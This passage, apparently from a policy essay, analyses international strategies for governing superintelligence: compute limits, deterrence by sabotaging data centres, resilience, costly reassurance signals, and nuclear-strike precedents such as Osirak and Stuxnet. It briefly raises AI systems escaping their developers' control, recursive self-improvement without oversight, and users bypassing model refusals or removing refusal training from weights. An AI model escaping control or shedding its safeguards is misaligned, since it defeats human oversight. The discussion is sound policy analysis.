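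His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations would, on its own, miss some very capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from a Chinese technology news site. Anthropic had supported that threshold as a starting point for a California law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations is ten times lower still, so it may well cover most of these models. But Scher and colleagues chose it for the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a training run of 10^24 operations in December 2026 would achieve what took about 10^25 in mid-2025, more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. Keeping the limit as strict as they intended would mean lowering it to about 10^23 by December 2026.

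The draft would let the director-general of the technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either superpower could therefore bring back the looser limit by withholding approval. The technical body would also test models trained below the prohibition threshold to find out how much developers could now achieve with a given amount of compute.

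Lower limits would require monitoring smaller and smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about verification in general, and adds that hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of almost four a year. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, so that algorithms stop improving and each threshold continues to correspond to the same level of capability.

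The ban seemed more feasible when people did nearly all AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much by themselves. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has since changed. A treaty that took effect now would have to control how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive monitoring. Interviews with researchers would also reveal less if AI agents were doing much of the work.

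Governments could try to limit something other than compute, such as pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss even if compute stays the same, so the loss reflects progress that a count of operations does not. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends tracking pretraining loss and proposes that companies commit not to pass agreed limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

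Kaplan objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. According to his figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of capabilities (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan would combine several safeguards, including capability tests, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

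Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, and by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model already exists. They propose limiting compute instead because inspectors can check it beforehand. Inspectors could use capability tests to tell when the compute limit had become too loose.

### Pressure to make rivals join

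The MIRI draft mostly describes how an agreement would work once the United States and China had accepted it. In *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay in his personal newsletter, the technology researcher Eric Drexler considers how one of them might push the other into an arrangement that benefits both. He would redirect the arms race, rather than stop it, towards defensive weapons and verification systems, which he expects advanced AI to make possible.

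Drexler illustrates the choice with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is the value to one's own side, and the second is the value to the rival.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **Seek domination** | +100, −100 | Anywhere from −100 to +100 for each |

He argues that informed governments would cooperate if they had confidence in each other, and that they don't because they think mutual security is technically impossible. With these payoffs, much depends on that confidence. If the uncertain contest is worth zero on average, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. It gets 100 instead of 95 if its rival cooperates, and zero instead of −100 if its rival does not.

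Verification could change the result. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and detection returns both sides to the uncertain contest, cheating is worth 100(1 − d), which is less than 95 once d exceeds 5%. Even poor inspections would deter cheating, but only because Drexler values domination so little above mutual security. If a government valued mutual security at 50, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheats. Drexler concedes in a note that his numbers may understate the appeal of crushing an adversary or recovering lost territory.

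He would apply the pressure mainly through warnings, a term he takes from Schelling. A threat commits a state to do something costly that it might later prefer not to do, such as using nuclear weapons to defend an ally. A warning is easier to believe because it only describes what the state would do anyway, such as defending its own territory. One government could warn another that an AI arms race might destroy them both, publish detailed evidence that a safer arrangement would work, and look for officials on the other side who agreed. If the rival understood the offer and still refused, its refusal would suggest hostile intentions, and the first government would naturally strengthen its forces.

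This is less provocative than threatening to bomb data centres, but it works only on a rival that accepts the evidence. A government that doubted the danger, or suspected that the verification system was a way to spy on it, might refuse for innocent reasons. It would then see the other side arming, as it would expect a state seeking domination to do.

Advocates outside government have suggested that European states apply the pressure, because they are unlikely to win the race and could lose much if someone else does. France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons, could form a coalition with other European countries and later invite Canada, Japan and South Korea. The coalition would warn every state that automating AI research outside a shared, transparent framework would threaten other states' security. It would back this warning with an escalation ladder much like MAIM's, from economic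 restrictions to missile strikes on data centres.

The intended result is an international organisation that holds most of the world's frontier compute in a few places. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30%, could shut down a dangerous project. This would close the gap in the MIRI draft, because no superpower could veto action against its own project. But the same rule would let a minority shut down a harmless project, and a superpower would give up far more control than under the MIRI draft.

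The idea has little support so far. One advocate doubts that France would act before AI had automated much of AI research, and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

### Who could coerce the United States or China

European states have some economic leverage. ASML's monopoly would let the Netherlands restrict the production of advanced chips almost anywhere. But the restriction would work slowly, because existing chips remain useful for a few years and the largest stocks belong to the countries the coalition wants to influence. The American government could respond by restricting Europe's access to Nvidia's chips and American AI models, or by questioning its commitment to defend Europe.

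French and British nuclear weapons give both countries some protection against retaliation, but they would not solve this problem, because a threat to strike an American data centre would be hard to believe from countries that rely on American military support. The threat would be most believable if their leaders were convinced that superintelligence was about to destroy or subjugate them, but by then it might be too late to negotiate anything as complicated as an international compute authority.

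The United States has more leverage over China than China has over it. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the US government already restricts their export. That leverage will shrink as China's chip industry grows. China could threaten to sabotage American data centres. Neither country could safely use military force against the other, since both can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

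Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China would bring in nearly every state through incentives and sanctions, and could suppress AI development in the rest. That is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips and have no nuclear weapons. But Russia has nuclear weapons, so an airstrike on a data centre there would carry many of the same dangers as one in China. Force is therefore most useful against the states least likely to build superintelligence first, and the two leading states would have to join mainly by choice.

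Fear of losing control could give states a reason to stop. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth G to the state that builds it, and that with probability r the state loses control and suffers a loss X. The expected value of building it is then (1 − r)G − rX. If r is 10%, this is negative when X is more than nine times G, which it might well be for a government that expected its whole population to die. If r is 1%, X would have to be more than 99 times G. A government convinced of the higher risk might stop without any threat from abroad, provided it believed its rivals would stop too. If it expected them to continue, it would face the danger whether or not it stopped.

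Neither government has shown that it shares this view. President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests a very high value of G. Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, which gives Beijing little reason to halt an industry it is trying to build. The companies have moved somewhat closer to this view. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and both he and Pachocki want shared measures for pacing AI. They are concerned with roughly the same red line that MAIM's proponents favour, but they propose to slow down voluntarily.

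A more modest beginning may be easier to accept. Barnett and Scher want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical means to halt AI development if they later decide to. The MIRI draft describes a possible path in which the United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and notify each other before large training runs. Neither would have to stop any AI development at these stages, and each would learn whether the other kept its word. During the delay, however, better algorithms would keep making the draft's compute limit less effective.

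## Resilience and reassurance as alternatives to threats

A government has little reason to attack a rival's AI project if the attack would probably fail, or if the government does not expect the rival to use AI to dominate it. Researchers at RAND have focused on how to make such attacks fail by protecting AI projects and the society around them. Patell and Guest, of the research organisations GovAI and IAPS, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would leave them alone even if it became powerful enough to crush them.

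Resilience and reassurance both affect the earlier calculation of when a preventive attack is worthwhile. If a government thinks a rival has probability p of dominating it, and an attack would stop the rival with probability s, the attack is worthwhile only if s × p exceeds the harm from the conflict divided by the harm from domination. That ratio is 10% if domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict. Resilience lowers s and reassurance lowers p, but some ways of lowering s also raise p.

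### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, follows from his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If no single breakthrough can give one state control over the rest, he sees little need for states to threaten each other's data centres. He worries more about a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a lethal pathogen, or an AI system causing serious harm on its own. In February 2026, he thought the first might come within months. Great powers would cause few of these emergencies, and bombing Chinese data centres would not help prevent them.

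Under Mazarr's proposal, the United States and China would begin by formally promising not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would make its promise official doctrine and be open about its military posture. Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He sees the pledges as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

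He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, detect misuse and loss of control early, and identify who is behind an attack. He expects this intelligence to become more important than reporting on foreign armed forces. Identifying an attacker may be difficult. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises included seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acted as American policymakers. In the games, China exploited public anger about AI and lost jobs, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond. A pledge not to attack means less if the victim cannot tell who broke it. Extensive spying could also undermine the pledge, because hackers who can observe a project can often sabotage it.

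Mazarr argues that the United States should keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind, since a government that fears this may act desperately. He thinks this is unlikely to happen. But if China follows the same rule, each country's effort to keep up gives the other a reason to go faster. Resilient Equilibrium does not limit the speed of the race, so it suits people who think the race itself is fairly safe.

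Mazarr's proposal centres on resilience, which *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. He applies this to both AI projects and society as a whole. The United States would hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, defend them actively, and keep spare capacity. It would also protect power and water systems, greatly improve cybersecurity, train the public, and practise running essential services with damaged equipment. Finally, it would preserve many ways of retaliating, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. Mazarr considers guaranteed retaliation the true source of peace between the nuclear powers.

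### AGI Rideout

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) shares much of this outlook but concentrates on preventing war. Karl Mueller also worked with Mazarr on RAND's 2025 critique of MAIM.

Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI ecosystem resilient, so that an attack or a crisis would not halt technological progress. They also want a resilient military position. Because a rival's AI-enabled weapons may improve quickly and unpredictably, the United States would develop ways to counter them before the rival was tempted to use them. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down, and they think the US government has only limited influence over the pace of AI. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview about the paper, they compare the transition to shooting rapids on an unmapped river,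 where getting through alive matters more than finishing first.

They took the word "rideout" from nuclear strategy, where it meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. They want to copy the change between the 1950s, when both superpowers feared a surprise attack, and the late 1960s, when their arsenals had become much harder to destroy. Wohlstetter had called for essentially this change. Leaders who were confident that their forces would survive had more options in a crisis and more room for error. David Frelinger, who started at RAND as a nuclear analyst, described time as an asset, because a president who could still retaliate the next day did not have to decide immediately.

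The equivalent for AI would be a government that can wait to find out whether a report of a rival's breakthrough is true. A government could wait if it believed its own AI projects and armed forces could cope with the breakthrough. It would not have to act on the first stolen document, which would help with the problem of false alarms under MAIM.

The superpowers had more than a decade to make this change, however, and AI may not allow as long. "Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI", an essay listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary*, suggests that the United States and its rivals may need to deliberately build the freedom of action that nuclear strategists took for granted. Some protective measures are quick, such as fixing software flaws and keeping copies of important models, but burying a large data centre would take years. By the AI Futures Project's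 forecast, AI could replace the best human researchers before that work was finished.

### The dispute over hardening data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, want the AI powers to agree not to fortify their data centres, because a threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage would work. Mazarr recommends fortifying them. Both positions have Cold War precedents. Hardened silos and hidden submarines made a first strike less tempting because the missiles would survive it, and Mazarr's argument treats data centres like those missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a fortified data centre like a missile defence, which the ABM Treaty limited because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack.

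Neither comparison fits very well. A hidden submarine mainly threatens a country that attacks first, but research continues at a protected data centre and could produce a way to disarm a rival that had attacked nobody. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a lead in AI could be decisive. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, a rival loses little when it can no longer destroy the data centre, but if an intelligence recursion could produce a decisive lead within months, the rival loses its last chance to prevent that lead.

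Hardening could also look like preparation for a breakout, meaning a rush to build superintelligence from behind strong defences. The table uses invented numbers to show how hardening could make an attack more likely before making it less likely. It assumes that the rival attacks if s × p is above 10%.

| Stage | Chance that an attack would succeed (s) | Rival's estimate of its chance of being dominated (p) | s × p | Does the rival attack? |
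|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 90% | 8% | 7.2% | No |
| During construction | 90% | 16% | 14.4% | Yes |
| After completion | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | No |

In this example, the finished defences work even though they have doubled the rival's suspicion. The danger comes during construction, when the rival has noticed the digging and can still destroy the site, as Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Mazarr would combine hardening with pledges, transparency and other confidence-building measures to limit the rise in p. He would add that there is no single breakthrough for a bunker to protect. That argument would reassure a rival that shares his view of AI progress, but one that expects a sudden leap would interpret the construction very differently.

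The items on Mazarr's list partly conflict, since hiding AI infrastructure makes it harder to reassure anyone about what is inside. Concealment also defeats the inspections that both MAIM and the MIRI draft agreement rely on. Better cybersecurity, backup power and spare capacity seem much less alarming, because a company running ordinary commercial services would want them too. Even Hendrycks accepts protection against terrorists. But a defence good enough to stop a capable terrorist group will also stop some of a superpower's milder sabotage, leaving the superpower with more violent options.

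Starting with the measures that would be useful under any strategy, and leaving the bunkers until later, if at all, seems sensible to me. A government could fairly quickly abandon a policy of leaving data centres exposed, but it could hardly persuade a rival that a completed bunker was vulnerable again. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) similarly argues that seven general strategies for superintelligence, including deterrence, a moratorium and acceleration, all depend on unsettled assumptions, and that a government loses options if it commits itself too early or too late.

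### Why a powerful state's promises are hard to believe

Protecting a data centre does not show how its owner would use the AI inside. Patell and Guest consider a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it easily could. They call such a use of AI "trampling". Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building trust.

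Proponents defend restraint as a matter of American self-interest. A preventive war with China would be extremely costly even if the United States won, so the United States might gain by giving up the option of overpowering China. During the Cold War, too, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to promote stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

Such a promise has to remain credible despite the "power shift problem". If a country seems trustworthy while it needs allies and trading partners, that is little evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed them. Penalties that look large today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer.

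The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. An election can replace the leaders who made a promise, and those who stay in office can change as they gain power. No American official has ever held the kind of power a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so a rival can't use past behavior to predict how one would use it.

### Costly signals

Promises are easy to make, so governments often try to show that they are sincere by taking on a burden. Patell and Guest classify these actions using a scheme by the political scientist Kai Quek, based on when a state bears the burden and whether its later conduct affects its size.

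| Signal | When the state pays | Familiar example | Would it hold back an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would damage its reputation if broken | Only if the penalty is larger than the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a base to defend an ally | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base each year | No |
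| Reducible cost | Now, but its later conduct can recover some of the cost | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | Only if it would forfeit more than it gained |

The examples mostly concern threats, where a state wants to show that it will fight. To show restraint, a state would have to pay a penalty if it fought, or get its money back if it did not.

An appendix to the paper uses a simple game to show why some of these signals fail. In the game, the American government is either aggressive or restrained, and a restrained government gains nothing from dominating its rival. Only the government knows which it is. It makes a promise that carries a penalty if broken, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not, the United States obtains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

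Suppose that each side would lose 10 in the war, that an aggressive government would gain 50 from domination, and that the rival would lose 100. If the United States does not exploit its advantage, each side gets zero.

If the penalty for breaking the promise is 60, an aggressive government that exploited its advantage would end up with 50 − 60 = −10, so it would do better to keep its word. The rival can work this out, so it has no need to attack, whichever kind of government it faces. If the penalty is only 20, an aggressive government would gain 30 by breaking the promise. It would still make the promise to avoid the war, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. The promise reassures the rival only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination.

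Paying in advance works worse. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would avoid a loss of 10 and then gain 50, so it would match any amount a restrained government was willing to pay. The same reasoning rules out installment costs, so a large American programme of peaceful gestures could be what a patient aggressor would choose.

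Patell and Guest find one exception, in which a promise does distinguish the two kinds of government. An aggressive government might fear that, if it left its advantage unused, its rival would catch up and threaten it. If it feared this more than a war now, and the penalty for breaking the promise were large enough, it would refuse to make the promise and so reveal that it was aggressive. The rival would then attack, so the exception does not help avoid war.

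Now suppose that the rival is certain the present government is restrained but sees a 15% chance that an aggressive one will replace it. With a penalty of only 20, the new government would break the promise. The rival's expected loss from waiting is 15% of 100, or 15, more than the 10 it would lose in a war, so it attacks. It would hold off only if it put the chance of an aggressive successor at 10% or less.

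With a penalty of 60, the change of government would not matter, because even an aggressive government would lose by breaking its word. A large enough penalty therefore solves the type shift problem. The power shift problem remains, because if AI raises the gain from domination to 500, a penalty of 60 would not restrain any government.

So large a penalty has no obvious source. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country benefited. Other governments usually hold a state to its word by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a state that dominated the world would not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think the United States would still care about some damage to its reputation, since it might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but that this would probably be too small a penalty.

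### Foreclosure guarantees

A foreclosure guarantee needs no penalty because it makes the forbidden act very difficult or impossible. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lacked the abilities needed to overpower a rival, such as designing new superweapons, or that they would refuse to use those abilities even if the president ordered them to.

Developers could attempt this through a model specification, a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. They could add respect for other countries' sovereignty, as promised in the UN Charter, and train their models to comply. A rival could read the published document and see whether it had changed. Verifying that the models complied would be much harder. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse. The rival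 would also have to be sure that no secret models existed, which would require tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States.

Even a model that always refused to help with an attack could be dangerous to a rival. It might invent a material or sensor for a peaceful purpose, and the armed forces could then use the invention in a weapon without further help from AI. It might also help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation of AI to pass the guarantee on to the next, but they warn that this could make mistakes permanent. Researchers who want to keep AI under control generally want to be able to change its goals, and the same technique could lock in malicious principles as easily as respect for sovereignty.

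### Measures that a rival could check

A more ordinary step would be for Congress to require the president to consult it before any first strike, nuclear or not. Foreign governments could read the law, but they would also know that presidents have used force without prior approval by arguing that an operation fell short of "hostilities", as in Libya in 2011, or of war, as in Syria in 2018. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week, but an attack by AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Congress would have to close such gaps and remove the exceptions that let a president restrict or delay what it learns about covert action. A rival would probably treat the law as evidence of American intentions but not rely on it.

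A physical pledge might be more convincing. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a reducible cost in the form of escrow, where a third party holds something valuable until the parties have met their obligations. Washington could attack the day after it got a cash deposit back, but it could leave chips in place indefinitely because it could still use them.

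Inspectors from the rival state could count the chips and check that the host controlled the building. They would also need to know roughly how many chips the United States had at home, since losing a tenth of its compute would hurt it much less than losing half. The United States might try to recover the chips by force, but the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival together. Escrow would leave part of America's AI within reach of others, much as under MAIM, but with agreed rules about when anyone could disable it.

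Patell and Guest also discuss active shields, an idea from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individuals, not the state that owns the weapons. To be reassured, a rival would need to inspect the weapons, trust that nobody could remove the restriction, and check that the United States was not building unrestricted replacements. Active shields would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, because the remaining weapons could still be used to attack.

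The hardest requirement is making the weapon impossible to fool. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might conceal a real attack to keep it locked. A restriction based on location would be simpler, since the weapon would only have to detect its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III nuclear missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. But this restriction would also prevent the missile from being used to retaliate, so Washington could accept it only on weapons it did not need for deterrence. Even purely defensive weapons are not always reassuring, since missile interceptors can support a first strike.

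Punishment could even be automatic, with evidence of an American first strike triggering a power cut to military data centres or a lock on other important assets. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar "snapback", under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic system would be harder for a dominant state to block, but a false alarm could be disastrous. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these more drastic arrangements today, and they are not sure it should.

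Some attempts at reassurance might frighten a rival instead. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready. The government's promises would also have to cover private companies, because a rival might not separate their work from the state's. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as an extension of American state power.

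### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They think real governments will be much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that Washington would use it against other countries. Each doubt reduces how much reassurance the rival needs.

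Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, which makes a 15% chance of an American advantage. If the rival would attack only when its chance of being dominated was above 10%, it would hold off as long as it thought the chance of American aggression was below two in three. A rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage would hold off only if it thought the chance of aggression was below one in ten. Modest measures such as new laws and regular diplomacy could plausibly reassure the first rival enough to prevent an attack, but not the second.

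This is a good answer for now, but it becomes weaker as AI improves, because the evidence that makes American dominance seem possible also removes the doubts that made reassurance easy. If the rival's estimates rose to 60% and 80%, it would attack unless it put the chance of American aggression below about 21%. The United States would then have to make more convincing promises while being more tempted to break them.

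In these examples the rival expects its attack to succeed. If it gave the attack only an even chance of success, the threshold would double, from about 21% to 42%. Resilience measures that make sabotage less likely to work without arousing much suspicion, such as better cybersecurity, therefore let less reliable promises suffice.

Patell and Guest also point out that a promise may need to last only until the rival catches up. A deposit of chips that held the United States back for a few years could give others time to advance or negotiate. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) supports part of this argument, predicting that most discoveries made with AI will spread quickly to America's rivals. But it advises Washington to use the short time before that happens to build a lasting strategic advantage. A Chinese official who read that advice would have reason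 to doubt that the United States would hold back during that time.

Regular talks could help with such doubts. Private assurances are easy to give, so they prove little, but repeating them over several years would let a rival notice if American aims were changing. Washington would also learn whether anyone believed its promises while it could still strengthen them.

Resilience and reassurance do not protect a rival against an American AI system that escapes American control. Mazarr includes work on alignment and control in his resilience programme, but the pledge not to attack that he proposes would still apply if China thought an American project was becoming uncontrollable. Promises about how Washington would use its AI would not address this danger, and hardened data centres would make the project harder for outsiders to stop. A government that worried mainly about loss of control would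 want to inspect the project or have some means of shutting it down.

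## Attacks on nuclear programmes as a precedent

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to disable Iran's nuclear programme. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants three months earlier, and they attacked again in 2026. States have attacked nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and these attacks are the closest precedent for those threatened under MAIM.

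A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Producing either material requires large, specialised plants, and attackers have usually targeted those.

### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy considered destroying China's nuclear plants before they could produce a bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed options that included sabotage by forces from Taiwan, a blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought an attack would be much less likely to escalate if the Soviet Union supported it. Kennedy's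 envoy raised the subject in Moscow in July, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained.

In September the son of Taiwan's leader proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou, and whether the Chinese would shoot the planes down on the way.

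The Americans also misunderstood what they would be attacking. Their analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. American spy planes had photographed the Lanzhou plant, but a State Department study judged that it was unfinished and might never be finished. The plant had begun producing highly enriched uranium in January 1964. A raid on Baotou, which the study considered the most feasible target for saboteurs, would have left Lanzhou running.

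The CIA's estimates of timing were no better. In August 1964 its analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. On 15 October, the day before China tested one, they revised the estimate to some time in the next six to eight months.

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist, wrote the State Department study. He estimated that destroying the plants would delay China by perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He saw some benefits, such as removing India's immediate reason to build its own bomb, but he did not think a Chinese bomb was dangerous enough to justify the risks. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that letting China test was better than an unprovoked American attack. They approached the Soviet Union once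 more, but its ambassador showed no interest.

The United States never openly threatened China's plants during this debate, so the case can't show whether a threat would have worked. One official suggested hinting at an attack in a public speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil the attack and give it an excuse for building the bomb. MAIM's proponents would face a similar problem, because a state has to know about a threat to be deterred by it, but sabotage works best as a surprise.

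Burr and Richelson conclude that restraint was wise, because China did not become more aggressive after acquiring the bomb. A defender of MAIM could reply that the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons with which to deter China, whose arsenal was small. If a rival's superintelligence could disarm those weapons, waiting to see how the rival behaved would be much more dangerous.

### Osirak and its aftermath

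On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy the French-supplied Osirak reactor in Iraq. The reactor had not yet started operating. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

Israel had tried sabotage first. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) describes how Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores at a French factory in 1979 and may have murdered engineers who worked for Iraq. Iraq went ahead with the reactor anyway.

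Saddam Hussein had publicly called the reactor's purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel knew where the reactor was, but nobody knew how quickly it could contribute to a bomb. Estimates of how much plutonium it could make differed by a factor of eight. The most sophisticated type of bomb requires roughly 5 kilograms, and the table shows how long the reactor would take to make that much under each estimate.

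| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, two years after the raid | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

These figures assume that nobody would have intervened, but Reiter thinks somebody would have. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. If they had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel. He therefore doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much, although the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years.

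Reiter also argues that the raid may have made Saddam more determined. Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from prison and put him to work on a secret programme, which grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's destruction while the new work went on elsewhere.

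By contrast, the analyst Jeremy Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved much harder. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found some truth in both accounts. In her view, the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme but also pushed it onto a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

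The raid probably did not cause all of the programme's growth, since Iraq's long war with Iran gave Saddam another reason to want nuclear weapons. Some of the raid's defenders argue that its lasting benefit was to keep Iraq from having a bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War interrupted the programme. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had still not solved several problems of bomb design by then, so Iraq would have lacked a bomb even without the raid.

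*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, is more favourable to the raid. It points out that the raid, and Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007, were followed by much longer delays than the technical damage alone would explain. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that a delay in AI development can give states time to reach a better arrangement. In Iraq, such an arrangement came only after a war over Kuwait that nobody had planned in 1981.

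### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, MAIM's precedent for covert sabotage, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it, but neither has officially admitted this.

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. In December 2010 it calculated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges across its enrichment plants.

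The delay Stuxnet caused is hard to measure because the centrifuges were already unreliable and sanctions made replacement parts difficult to buy. Stuxnet avoided the deaths and open hostilities that an air strike might have caused, and Iran's response was limited. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacks on US banks that began in 2011, which many analysts regard as retaliation.

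Stuxnet was designed to make the damage look like ordinary breakdowns, so for a while Iran's engineers did not know that anyone was attacking them. This concealment helped the sabotage but prevented it from serving as a warning. After Iran learned the cause, it continued to expand its nuclear programme.

### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in during the 12-day war that followed. The attackers had much better information than Kennedy had. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had been visiting Iranian facilities almost every day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). An important gap was a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June and the inspectors had planned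 to visit the day the bombing started.

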